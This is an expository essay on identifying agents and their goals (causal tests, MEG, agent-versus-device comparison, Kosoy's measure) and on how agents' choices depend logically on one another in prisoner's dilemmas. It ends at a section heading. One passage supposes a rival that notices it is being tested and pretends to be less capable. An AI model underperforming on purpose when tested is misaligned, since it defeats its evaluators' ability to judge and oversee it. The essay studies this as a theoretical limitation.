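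A finished program can still bargain. If it reads an offer, works out what accepting would bring and answers accordingly, it adapts to changes in what accepting would bring, even though its code is fixed. To test whether a program adapts, the experimenter has to make changes that the program can take into account. The mouse learns about the ice over repeated trials, so a change to a single trial would have no effect on its rule. Similarly, an agent that secretly rewired a rival's power supply for one minute might wrongly conclude that the rival wasn't an agent.

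Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct picture under five assumptions. Two of these are that the experimenter can set every mechanism in any way and that every agent responds optimally to every change. The second assumption rules out a rival that notices the experiment and pretends to be less capable than it is.

Another assumption is that each agent's decisions and utilities form a separate cluster, but this fails in cases that matter for bargaining. If a person and a robot share one utility function, the algorithm treats them as a single agent. That may do little harm, since parties with identical aims have nothing to bargain over, but it hides the fact that only the person knows what those aims are.

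The other, more awkward failure occurs when one agent's action affects only a second agent's payoff, while the second agent's action affects the first's. The first agent can still gain from its decision rule, because the second adjusts to that rule. Kenton and colleagues' assumptions exclude agents that plan this way, so the algorithm classifies the first agent's decision as a chance event. It could therefore miss an agent that does well because others know it repays favours.

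### How well a goal predicts behaviour

An agent often can't run these experiments on a rival. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing a given goal.

A utility function alone predicts only perfect behaviour, and few real systems are perfect. So for every average level of utility that a policy could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a family of predictions, from hopeless to flawless, that assume as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of success. They then find the member of the family that best predicts the actual behaviour and compare it with guessing at random:

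MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | o) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here m is a policy from the family, d is the action the system takes, o is what it observes beforehand, and n is the number of actions available. The sum is over the system's decisions, and the expectation E is over its actual behaviour.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. With one decision, every policy in the family chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(β × utility), where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. The policy that best predicts the mouse has β = log 2, which gives the two actions weights of 2 and 1/2, and so probabilities of 80% and 20%. The average logarithm of the probability assigned to the mouse's move is −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse's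 score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice.

A system that moves at random scores 0, and so does any system that can't affect what it supposedly wants. Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, which is sensible because the units are arbitrary. But the constant can be negative, so a mouse that flees the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues leave the sign out of the score for simplicity, but they point out that one can add a minus sign when the system does worse than chance, which a bargainer should certainly do.

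They also make several objections to the causal test. Someone has to label some variables as mechanisms, and Kenton and colleagues give no rule for doing so. The two mouse examples can have the same causal structure, with the cheese's position affecting what the mouse does. The algorithms find an agent if the modeller labels that position a mechanism, but not if the modeller treats it as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes. The test also requires the utility to be among the variables already, gives only a yes or no, and is hard to carry out on a real system.

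MacDermott and colleagues tested their method on a small scale. In a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row, a program had to get from one top corner to the other while wind sometimes pushed it upwards. They started with an optimal policy and made it choose at random more and more often. The method's score fell towards zero, as expected. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge of the corner. The score for the real goal fell because more policies now did well, so success was weaker evidence that a policy was pursuing that goal.

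When the method searched for a goal instead, the score stayed high. The program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that rewarded only those squares explained its path better than its real goal did. An agent that inferred its rival's aims this way could conclude that the rival would accept only one outcome when it would have accepted several, and miss a deal that suited both.

An observer can also mistake a system's means for its ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, it looks at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. A rival that wants electricity only to finish a calculation will therefore appear to want electricity at least as much as the answer. An agent bargaining with this rival might be able to give it the answer without giving anything up, but won't think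 of this if it has recorded electricity as the rival's aim.

The choice of variables matters more generally. With a rich enough set of utility functions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score for wanting to do exactly what it does. A narrower set may omit the goal a system is pursuing, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating a low score as a lack of evidence for goals, not as evidence that there are none. The score also covers only the situations the system encounters, which they call the method's main drawback compared with the causal test.

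### Agents and devices

MEG has no cut-off above which a system counts as an agent. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, get a probability by making two kinds of description compete. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description gives a goal and supposes that the system mostly does what serves it. Orseau and colleagues call their averages over all the descriptions of each kind M_d and M_g, and treat the two kinds as equally likely at the start. After watching what the system does, Bayes' rule gives

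P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g),

where each M now stands for the probability that its descriptions gave to the observed behaviour.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. That makes 24 possible situations and about 10^14 deterministic rules. As an agent, it wants one of the balloons and takes the best step towards it except for occasional errors. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description assigned to five of the paths, so lower is better:

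| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon by a detour, 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then off to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Each difference is the logarithm of the odds, so the straight path's difference of about 6.9 means an agent is roughly 900 times as likely as a device. The detour still looks like the work of an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach by accident. The fourth result depends on allowing the agent to change its goal. If it has to keep one goal throughout, the agent description's figure rises to 92.1 and the device description becomes more likely. An observer who assumes fixed goals could therefore mistake a rival whose aims may shift during a negotiation for a device.

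Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case between device and agent, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. They consider the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, clearly an agent. Describing it as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. Kenton and colleagues would normally call the training process the agent instead, because the network only reacts to the board and its numbers no longer change.

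Kenton and colleagues have two objections to the comparison. A single yes-or-no choice is already as short as a description can be, so adding a goal can't shorten it. The comparison also uses only what the system actually did, so it could classify a rock that happens to fit a pipe as an agent. The result depends on the priors too. If the device descriptions include every possible program, some are general-purpose planners with a goal written in, so the shortest device description is longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices that take a long time to compute. But this penalty wouldn't count the planning in agent descriptions, so everything might look like an agent, and they suggest penalising goals more heavily to compensate.

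### Counting the policies that do as well

All of these methods start with variables that somebody chose, or with a stream of inputs and outputs. Kosoy and Appel's intelligence measure starts with a program, which is the form in which infra-Bayesian physicalism lists its candidates. It needs three other things: a prior over what the world is like, a loss function, and a baseline, which is a probability distribution over policies that the program might have followed. For a program G,

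intelligence = −log₂ Pr[ L(π) ≤ L(G) ],

where π is a policy drawn at random from the baseline. L(G) is the loss expected from what the program actually does, and L(π) is the loss expected if the same code had followed π instead. The bridge transform supplies those counterfactuals. If one baseline policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the program, the score is 10 bits. If the program's output makes no difference to the loss, all the policies tie and the score is 0.

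Suppose a thermostat reads either "cold" or "warm" and turns the heater on or off. Of the four possible rules, only the thermostat's own is best in both cases. If all four are equally likely in the baseline, it scores 2 bits. That is the most such a simple device can score, and far less than a program that can choose among thousands of replies could score. The prior helps exclude lucky accidents, because a rock that fits one pipe perfectly does badly when the expected loss covers pipes of many widths.

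Kosoy's PreDCA proposal turns the measure round. Instead of fixing the loss function and scoring the program, it fixes the program and looks for the utility function on which the program does surprisingly well. Each candidate U receives a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr[ π does at least as well as G on U ],

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. In logarithms, a candidate's weight is its intelligence score minus its length. Say that the rival scores 10 bits if it wants electricity, and that this aim takes 6 bits to describe. It scores 12 bits if it wants electricity only at night, which takes 11. The first aim has 4 bits to spare and the second has 1, so the first is 2^3 = 8 times as likely.

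If the baseline is well chosen, the subtraction deals with the trivial utility function that rewards a program for doing exactly what it does. Suppose the baseline favours simple policies by giving each a probability of 2 to the minus its length. A program with a 200-bit policy then scores about 200 bits on the trivial function, but describing the function also takes about 200 bits, so nothing is left over. A baseline that makes all policies equally likely doesn't have this safeguard. A program that answers "no" to every one of 1,000 possible messages would score 1,000 bits on a utility function that rewards saying no. That function has a very short description, so the subtraction would barely lower the score, and the broken program would look like a determined negotiator.

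The calculation cannot be done exactly, because no program can compute K(U) in general. In the original version of the theory, the monotonicity principle also limits which aims the search can find.

The methods therefore give different results for the thermostat. It fails the causal test unless we include the factory. The Bayesian comparison is inconclusive. MEG gives it the highest score possible for a two-way choice, if we test it for wanting a comfortable room, and Kosoy and Appel's measure gives it 2 bits. The causal test seems closest to what a bargainer needs, because an offer changes what the other party's actions lead to. The other methods are more useful for choosing which candidates to test first and for making a first guess at what they want.

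### Why behaviour does not settle preferences

An agent can badly misjudge a rival's aims even if it knows everything the rival would ever do. Suppose the rival turns down 3 units of electricity, though it gets nothing without an agreement. It might want electricity and be holding out for more, or it might want electricity but make a systematic mistake about offers from strangers. It might also want to go without, or want nothing at all and refuse everything by reflex. Each explanation calls for a different next offer.

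*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how hard this problem is. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. The person's policy is then p(R). The observer knows the whole policy and environment and tries to infer p and R.

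A person's preferences cannot be inferred from their behaviour without further assumptions. For any policy and any reward function R, there is a planner that turns R into that policy, namely the planner that ignores its input and always produces the policy. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any preferences. An observer acting on the person's behalf also cannot rule out large regret, because whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible.

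The usual remedy in such cases is Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces p and R. Any correct pair produces the policy in one easy step, by applying p to R, so no correct pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three silly pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy either:

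- a planner that ignores rewards and always follows the policy, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that grabs the smallest immediate reward, with the previous reward function reversed.

All three are therefore close to the simplest possible explanations. Worse, we can turn any sensible pair of planner and reward into its opposite by reversing the reward and having the planner reverse it back. This adds only a few bits to the explanation, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person who wants electricity from one who hates it and is thoroughly bad at avoiding it.

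Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would endorse is much more complex than the silly ones. They argue for this but don't prove it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A proper account of the planner would have to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and sometimes change their minds, so the right account seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

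Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the same argument might count against using simplicity in physics, where it seems to work well. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and starting conditions, but they could also give a silly explanation, with an empty law and a complete record of everything that happened. The reply gives some reason to doubt the conjecture. If a person's brain really contains something like a planner and a reward, the shortest description of the person's behaviour may include them, and the sensible explanation may be about as short as the silly ones. Simplicity still wouldn't favour the sensible explanation if they were equally short. The results about the three silly pairs and the reversed reward don't depend on the conjecture.

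Armstrong and Mindermann draw a milder conclusion themselves. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think a few modest ones, combined with plenty of data, might be enough to infer what someone wants. One approach they consider promising starts with a planner that is rational apart from random noise, then adjusts it to fit someone whose errors are systematic.

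The four methods above can give answers only because they already contain such assumptions. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents respond optimally, and Orseau and colleagues assume that they take the best step except for random slips. Kosoy's formula favours aims on which the program beats most alternatives, so it excludes both the rival that wants nothing and the rival that hates electricity and keeps acquiring it. MEG without its minus sign doesn't distinguish an aim from its opposite, so in that respect it reproduces Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

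These assumptions are reasonable for a well-built program. If the rival is a good optimiser and the agent can watch it in enough different situations, the remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless, since it concerns only the zero point and units of the rival's utility. The assumptions are risky when the rival makes systematic mistakes, because the agent will read the mistakes as preferences and may then offer the rival something it would regret accepting.

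Looking inside the rival might help, since the theorem concerns an observer who knows only behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues for starting from mechanisms because very different internal processes can produce the same performance. A necessary condition would let an agent rule out candidates without confirming any. That would complement the original bridge transform, which can confirm that a program is running but never that it isn't.

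*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more pessimistic about both routes. It argues that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that every score shows only how well some formal model fits the system. Accounts based on mechanisms have trouble too, because somebody has to say which part of the machinery is the goal. The agent needs only a good fit to predict the rival's next move. But a division of the electricity also depends on how strongly the rival prefers one amount to another, and two models that fit the same behaviour equally well may imply different strengths of preference.

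### Finding the boundary

Most of these methods skip an earlier step, which is to pick out the system from its surroundings, such as a building full of cables and shared servers. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system", with its inputs and outputs already marked. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) likewise builds its working definition around a "distinguished entity".

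Kenton and colleagues show that the agents and goals their algorithms find depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out a utility variable, the algorithms label its causes in the model as utilities instead, and if a decision is left out, they label its effects as decisions. The level of detail can also change the number of agents. In one common design for learning programs, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model of such a program, the algorithms find two agents, an actor that wants the critic to predict high reward and a critic that wants to predict accurately. In a coarser model, they find one agent, which wants reward.

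One proposal for finding an agent's boundary automatically uses Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside statistically. Once we know the blanket's state, learning about the inside doesn't help us predict the outside, and vice versa. For the rival's server, the blanket might be the network port and the power cable. The search needs no labels, only statistics about which variables vary together. But rocks have blankets too, and so does the whole building, so finding one shows where something might end but not whether it is an agent. Blankets also follow physical connections, whereas a single program may run across several machines that it shares with other programs.

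Slot-based methods from machine learning start with raw data such as video. In slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, a fixed number of slots compete to account for the parts of an image, and the network learns to reconstruct the image from the slots. Each slot tends to end up representing one object. This gives an agent a set of candidates without anyone having to label them, but the set includes chairs as well as people, so the agent would still have to test each candidate for goals. Video also wouldn't show the rival's code.

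Two recent papers treat the boundary as part of what makes something an agent. One of them, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), lists four conditions: a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The paper claims that whether a system meets these conditions depends on a reference frame, meaning prior commitments about how to measure each one, and that the same thermostat can pass in one frame and fail in another. This fits the verdicts above fairly well. It also means that two bargainers could disagree about which agents are taking part in the bargain without either being wrong.

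*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes stricter criteria, for biologists who want something they can test in a laboratory. A system is autonomous if it produces and maintains the conditions for its own continued existence. It is goal-directed if its organisation also steers it towards states that keep it viable, and it is an agent if it also uses its own internal anticipation to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it applies fixed feedback to variables that somebody else chose. The rival probably wouldn't qualify either, because each criterion builds on the one before, and a program on a rented server does nothing to keep itself in existence. But the rival can refuse a deal, so this looks like the wrong standard for a bargainer, even if it is useful for studying cells.

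Infra-Bayesian physicalism does not have to find an agent's physical edge, because its candidates are programs, and a program's code defines where it begins and ends. But programs can contain other programs, so a similar difficulty remains. Suppose the server runs the rival's code and then passes its answer to a spending check, which can turn "accept" into "reject". Both the rival's code and the larger program that includes the check are on the list of running computations. The rival's code may have the more recognisable aims, but the larger program's answer decides whether there is a deal.

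## How another agent's choice depends on one's own

Suppose the agent in the building now knows that another program is an agent, and roughly what it wants. It still doesn't know whether the other program's choice depends on its own. Causal dependence is fairly easy to check, because the agent can make an offer and see how the other program responds. Logical dependence is harder to detect, because nothing passes between the two programs. Decision theorists also disagree about whether it should affect a choice.

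### Facing an exact copy

Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma from the first section once against an exact copy of itself. The payoffs are still 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects.

A causal reasoner assigns a fixed probability p to its copy cooperating. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2p, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so the causal reasoner doesn't need to know anything about its opponent, not even that it is a copy. Soares and Fallenstein note that many decision theorists accept this conclusion, but they themselves object that the calculation relies on cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, which cannot happen.

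An evidential reasoner needs the probability that the other player cooperates, given each of its own actions. If the other player is an exact copy, this probability is 1 when the reasoner cooperates and 0 when it defects, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. The reasoner doesn't need to know why the two actions are correlated, but it must have some uncertainty about its own choice to avoid the division by zero described in the first section.

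A functional reasoner has to know that both machines run the same computation. It then concludes that if that computation returned "cooperate", both players would cooperate. A long record of matching moves would be enough for the evidential reasoner, but for the functional reasoner it is only evidence that the two machines might share a computation.

An updateless reasoner needs the same knowledge but chooses a policy. In a single game with nothing to observe beforehand, a policy is just an action, so the reasoner cooperates for the same reason. Choosing a policy rather than an action matters when the copies see different things. Suppose one machine is red and the other blue, and each can see its own colour. The policy "defect if red, cooperate if blue" gives the red machine 3 and the blue one 0. An agent that hasn't yet seen its colour, and is equally likely to be either, expects 1.5 from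 this policy and 2 from cooperating in both colours. An agent that starts reasoning only after it sees red needs a further argument that its output on "red" is related to its copy's output on "blue".

Causal reasoners can also end up cooperating with their copies if they prepare before being copied. Soares and Fallenstein imagine one that can rewrite its own code. Before the copying, a rewrite would cause both future players to cooperate, so the agent expects a payoff of 2 instead of 1 and makes the change. After the copying, a rewrite would affect only one machine, so the agent would not make it, even though its preferences are the same.

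### When partial dependence is enough

Few opponents are exact copies, so we need to know how strong the link has to be. Let p now be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and q the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating pays 2p, and defecting pays 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. An evidential reasoner should therefore cooperate when

2p > 1 + 2q, or p − q > 1/2.

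Cooperation is better only if it raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more than one half. This is more demanding than matching more than half the time. If the other player matches the agent with probability r, whatever the agent does, then p is r and q is 1 − r, so r has to be above 3/4:

| Probability of a match | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
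| 80% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The threshold is the player's loss from cooperating divided by the other player's gain. In this game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so the threshold is one half. If it raised the other player's payoff by 10 instead, a shift of more than one tenth would be enough. Weak dependence can therefore matter a lot when the possible gains are large.

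Accurate prediction alone does not make another agent's choice depend on one's own. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI system in a prisoner's dilemma with its programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict cooperation, the system's expected payoff is 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. But if they intend to defect whatever they predict, the system's choice makes no difference to theirs, and it should defect too. The system therefore has to know both how accurate the prediction is and how the programmers will act on it.

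A functional reasoner can use the same inequality, but it calculates p and q differently. Suppose a voltage fault pushes every program on the circuit towards defecting. An evidential reasoner that hasn't noticed the fault would treat its own defection as evidence that the others will defect. A functional reasoner would ignore that correlation, because changing the output of its computation wouldn't change the voltage.

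### Who draws the graph

So far the agent has simply known p and q. Timeless decision theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory, represents a decision problem as a graph. One node can stand for the output of a computation, with arrows leading to every machine that runs it. This can express the link between an agent and its copy, but the theory needs the right graph to start with and has no method for working out which choices depend on the same node. An informal rule for the easiest case is that two identical computations can't be independent, so any graph that makes them independent is wrong. The rule doesn't help with two programs that are merely similar.

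Soares and Fallenstein find the same gap in updateless decision theory. A copy of the agent may be hard to recognise because it is written in another programming language or its code is deliberately obscured. Even a perfect detector of copies would not be enough. If an opponent mirrors the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the graph needs one node for the agent's computation and another for the source of randomness. An opponent that acts on a rough model of the agent's behaviour, without ever referring to its code, is even harder to represent.

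### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a method that needs no graph. It treats the environment, including all the other agents, as one program that outputs the agent's payoff. Given the source code of that program and of the agent, it does the following:

1. Start with the best possible payoff.
2. For each of the agent's policies, look for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that if the agent's code returns this policy, the environment's code returns this payoff.
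3. Choose the first policy that has such a proof. If there are none, move to the next-best payoff and repeat.

Against an exact copy, the search begins with a payoff of 3. It finds no proof for either action, because the agent can get 3 only if the two players act differently. It then tries 2 and finds a proof that if the agent's code returns "cooperate", both players cooperate and the payoff is 2. The agent therefore cooperates. It doesn't need to be told that its opponent is a copy, because the proof search finds every place where the agent's code runs. This would also work for a copy in another programming language, provided that one can prove in arithmetic that the two programs give the same output.

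A proof about a choice's payoff can be valid without describing what would happen if the program made that choice. This is called a spurious counterfactual. Take a program that always returns "low", in an environment that pays 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". Arithmetic can prove that this program never returns "medium". Since a false premise implies anything, it can also prove the statement "if the program returns medium, the payoff is 3". If the search considers "medium" before "high", it will then report that "medium" is the best choice.

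The method has some protection against misleading proofs when it analyses its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein report a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2014) that it then picks the best policy for which any outcome is provable. If it chose a policy because arithmetic had proved that it wouldn't, arithmetic would have proved something false, and we assume that it doesn't. Starting from the best payoff also helps with the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills from the first section. The search finds the proof that taking the ten yields ten before it considers any lower payoff, so a misleading proof that the ten yields nothing never affects the choice.

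A bargainer also has to reason about other programs, and the protection doesn't apply to them. If the rival's code provably refuses 4 units, one can also prove that the rival would have handed over the whole building if it had accepted. An agent that used such proofs to judge what its rival stood to gain would get meaningless answers.

The method also needs an idealised device to detect when no proof exists, and it has trouble with chance and with agents that are searching for proofs about it. FairBot, which the next section describes, uses proofs for the narrower task of checking whether an opponent will cooperate. One could replace the method's proofs with probabilities conditional on the agent's code returning each policy, but this brings back the evidential reasoner's difficulty with options that it is certain not to take. The essay *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than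 ever* (UDT is updateless decision theory) lists the definition of logical counterfactuals as an open problem.

### A few defectors among many cooperators

An agent can reason correctly about its copies and still earn less than other agents. In the 2TDT-1CDT problem, named after timeless and causal decision theory, agents are paired at random and each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma once. Suppose 99% of the agents are updateless reasoners, 1% are causal reasoners, and no agent can tell which kind it is facing.

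If the updateless agents cooperate, each has a 99% chance of meeting another cooperator, so its average payoff is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.98. If they all defected, each would get 1, so they cooperate. The causal agents defect and average 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98.

Perfect recognition reverses the ranking. The updateless agents can then cooperate with each other and defect against the causal agents, which gives them 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.99. The causal agents get 1 in every game. Compared with anonymous play, each updateless agent gains only 0.01, while each causal agent loses 1.98.

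*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* treats the anonymous case as an unsolved problem. Causal and updateless agents face the same situation, and no agent reads another's mind, yet the causal agents do better. A causal agent in this population should therefore avoid becoming updateless or handing its decisions to an updateless agent. This raises the question of whether people considering updateless reasoning should adopt it, since they may be in the causal agent's position.

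Defenders reply that the updateless agents have chosen the best policy available to them. The defectors' choices don't depend on theirs, so the updateless agents can treat the defectors as a fixed part of the environment. If every agent were causal, each would get 1, which is worse for everyone. The reply is weaker if somebody put the defectors there because the updateless agents would cooperate. A policy of cooperating then attracts defectors, which gives the updateless agents a reason to refuse to cooperate.

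The disagreement is about what to hold fixed when comparing two decision theories. One example is an opponent that contains a copy of a particular updateless agent and always does what that agent would do against it. The updateless agent cooperates and gets 2, because the opponent would defect if the agent defected. A causal agent that meets the same opponent defects and gets 3. Critics say the opponent is just a program that always cooperates, and that the causal agent is right to exploit it. Defenders say the causal agent had an easier problem, because the opponent didn't contain a copy of the causal agent.

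Both descriptions are accurate, and neither shows that an updateless agent would gain by defecting. But the example shows that a procedure's payoff depends on how many others use it. If a share s of the population is updateless, the updateless agents get 2s from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate only when s is above one half, the same threshold as before. As long as they cooperate, each defector gets 1 more than each of them. If the more successful kind also reproduces faster, the cooperators' share shrinks until cooperating is no longer better for them than defecting. This would not happen if the updateless agents could recognise defectors.

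### Learning from one's own choices

In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues proposed embedded universal predictive intelligence, a framework in which an agent can learn how other agents' choices depend on its own without seeing anybody's source code. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate from it. An agent in this framework has beliefs about whole universes that contain it, and it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Each action it takes is then evidence about which universe it is in and, if some of those universes contain similar agents, about what those agents will do.

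The agent uses evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues chose it partly because functional decision theory is hard to formalise for a sequence of decisions, and partly because current AI models that predict sequences already estimate the conditional probabilities that evidential decision theory needs.

In one example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each cares only about the current round, so the threat of later punishment gives neither a reason to cooperate. They don't know that they are identical. Each assigns probability α to the other following exactly the same policy as itself, and 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same pool.

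Suppose both have defected for k rounds, and let m be the prior probability that a policy from the pool would do that against a defector. If the players are copies, only one policy had to turn out this way, which has probability m. If they are independent, two policies did, which has probability m². By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other player is a copy is now

α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Considering a cooperative move doesn't change this number, because a cooperative move is equally likely from a copy and from an independent player. If the other is a copy, the agent's cooperation takes the probability that it cooperates from 0 to 1. If it is independent, the agent's choice says nothing about it. So cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates by exactly the agent's belief that it faces a copy, and the agent should cooperate once that belief is above one half. Rearranging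 gives the condition that Meulemans and colleagues state:

α > m / (1 + m).

Say that α is 0.2, and that the pool gives the following values of m:

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Belief that the other is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

The agents defect three times, then cooperate from the fourth round on. Their defections help them reach cooperation, because each matching move is evidence that they are similar. Whether they get there depends on their starting belief. If the pool contains too many policies that would defect for ever, m never falls far enough, and two identical agents defect in every round.

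Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor favours a high α, since a universe with two identical agents has a description roughly half as long as one with two different agents of the same complexity. This argument is plausible for copies of one program but less persuasive for a rival with different aims, because the description would have to include whatever makes the rival different.

Their general results need two main assumptions. The first, which they call a grain of truth, is that the agent's prior gives positive probability to the true universe, which includes the agent itself and the other learners. The second, a grain of uncertainty, is that the prior gives positive probability to every possible history, so that the agent can evaluate actions it will never take.

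The grain of truth is hard to get because if an agent adds its opponent's actual policy to the possibilities it considers, its own best policy may change. The opponent then has to add that new policy, which may change the opponent's best policy in turn. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is an idealised predictor that escapes this loop, and offer it as an alternative to the reflective oracles from the first section. The predictor starts with a prior over all computable universes that favours simple ones.

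In repeated games where every agent can see all the moves, agents that meet both assumptions come to predict play accurately. They approach what the framework calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs fit what actually happens. Mutual cooperation between twins is one such equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. If all the agents share the same beliefs about how their policies depend on each other, they approach an embedded equilibrium, in which a single account of that dependence is used to evaluate every agent's deviations. If they believe that their policies are independent, they approach ordinary Nash equilibrium.

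When agents may see different things and be unsure of the rewards, as they can outside repeated games, the equilibrium condition rules out almost nothing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent may wrongly believe that any change in its behaviour would lead to disaster. It then never changes, so it never discovers its mistake. Two bargainers could settle permanently on a bad deal this way, each expecting disaster if it asked for anything else.

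In that wider setting, an observer also can't tell from an agent's behaviour what kind of dependence it believes in. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that hold separate beliefs about themselves and their environment, and suspect that the environment copies their moves. These agents can end up cooperating, just as the embedded ones do. They wrongly think that their cooperation causes the other player's, but nothing they observe contradicts this.

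### Reasoners that are less alike

Meulemans and colleagues measure how similar an agent's beliefs make its policy π and its environment ν, which includes the other agents. The measure is the logarithm of

w(π, ν) / (w(π)w(ν)),

where w is the prior probability of each. It is zero if the agent treats the two as independent and positive if they are more likely to occur together. In the example with α = 0.2, take a policy that makes up a tenth of the pool. The chance that both players have it is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028, against 0.01 if their policies were independent, so the ratio is 2.8.

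Meulemans and colleagues prove that under their simplicity prior the average of this measure is always positive. That average can be tiny, while the prisoner's dilemma needs a shift of more than one half, so the proof does not show that any two reasoners are linked strongly enough to meet that threshold. They also point out that a prior can link policies and environments strongly and still give exactly the same predictions as one that treats them as independent. The measure describes the agent's beliefs, and a bargainer still has to work out p and q.

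Updateless decision theory assumes that an agent has its own source code and can treat the question of how its choice is linked to other agents' choices as a mathematical one. Humans don't have their own source code, and *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* asks how they are supposed to reason about such links. People with similar training often make similar choices, but that doesn't tell us whether they would still do so in a situation new to them. A measured similarity score, which a later section covers, would provide some of the missing information.

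The doubt is strongest when one reasoner is far more capable than the other. Suppose a person is deciding whether to program an AI system to cooperate in a dilemma that a vastly more capable descendant of the system will face a thousand years later. The person's choice is probably linked mostly to the choices of other humans, and perhaps of other evolved species, while the descendant's would be linked mostly to those of other superintelligent systems. Even if the person and the descendant want the same things, their choices may be correlated with those of different agents.

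That can lead them to opposite conclusions. Suppose the descendant's cooperation would raise the probability that a superintelligent system cooperates from 0.1 to 0.9. The descendant should then cooperate. But if the person's decision to program cooperation would raise that probability only from 0.45 to 0.5, the person's expected payoff is 1.0 from programming cooperation and 1.9 from programming defection. The person would want to stop the descendant from acting on its stronger correlation with the system.

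One way to avoid the conflict is to assume that other agents respond only to the descendant's final policy, and not to the reasoning that produced it. A person who fixes the policy in advance then has the same influence as a descendant who works it out later. Some decision theorists accept this assumption because it makes the theory manageable, and others think it is too strong to rely on in practice. It seems reasonable when the other party can inspect the final policy, but it is much harder to defend when the other party is only reasoning in a similar way somewhere else, as in proposals for cooperation between distant regions of the universe.

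## Recognition by reading source code

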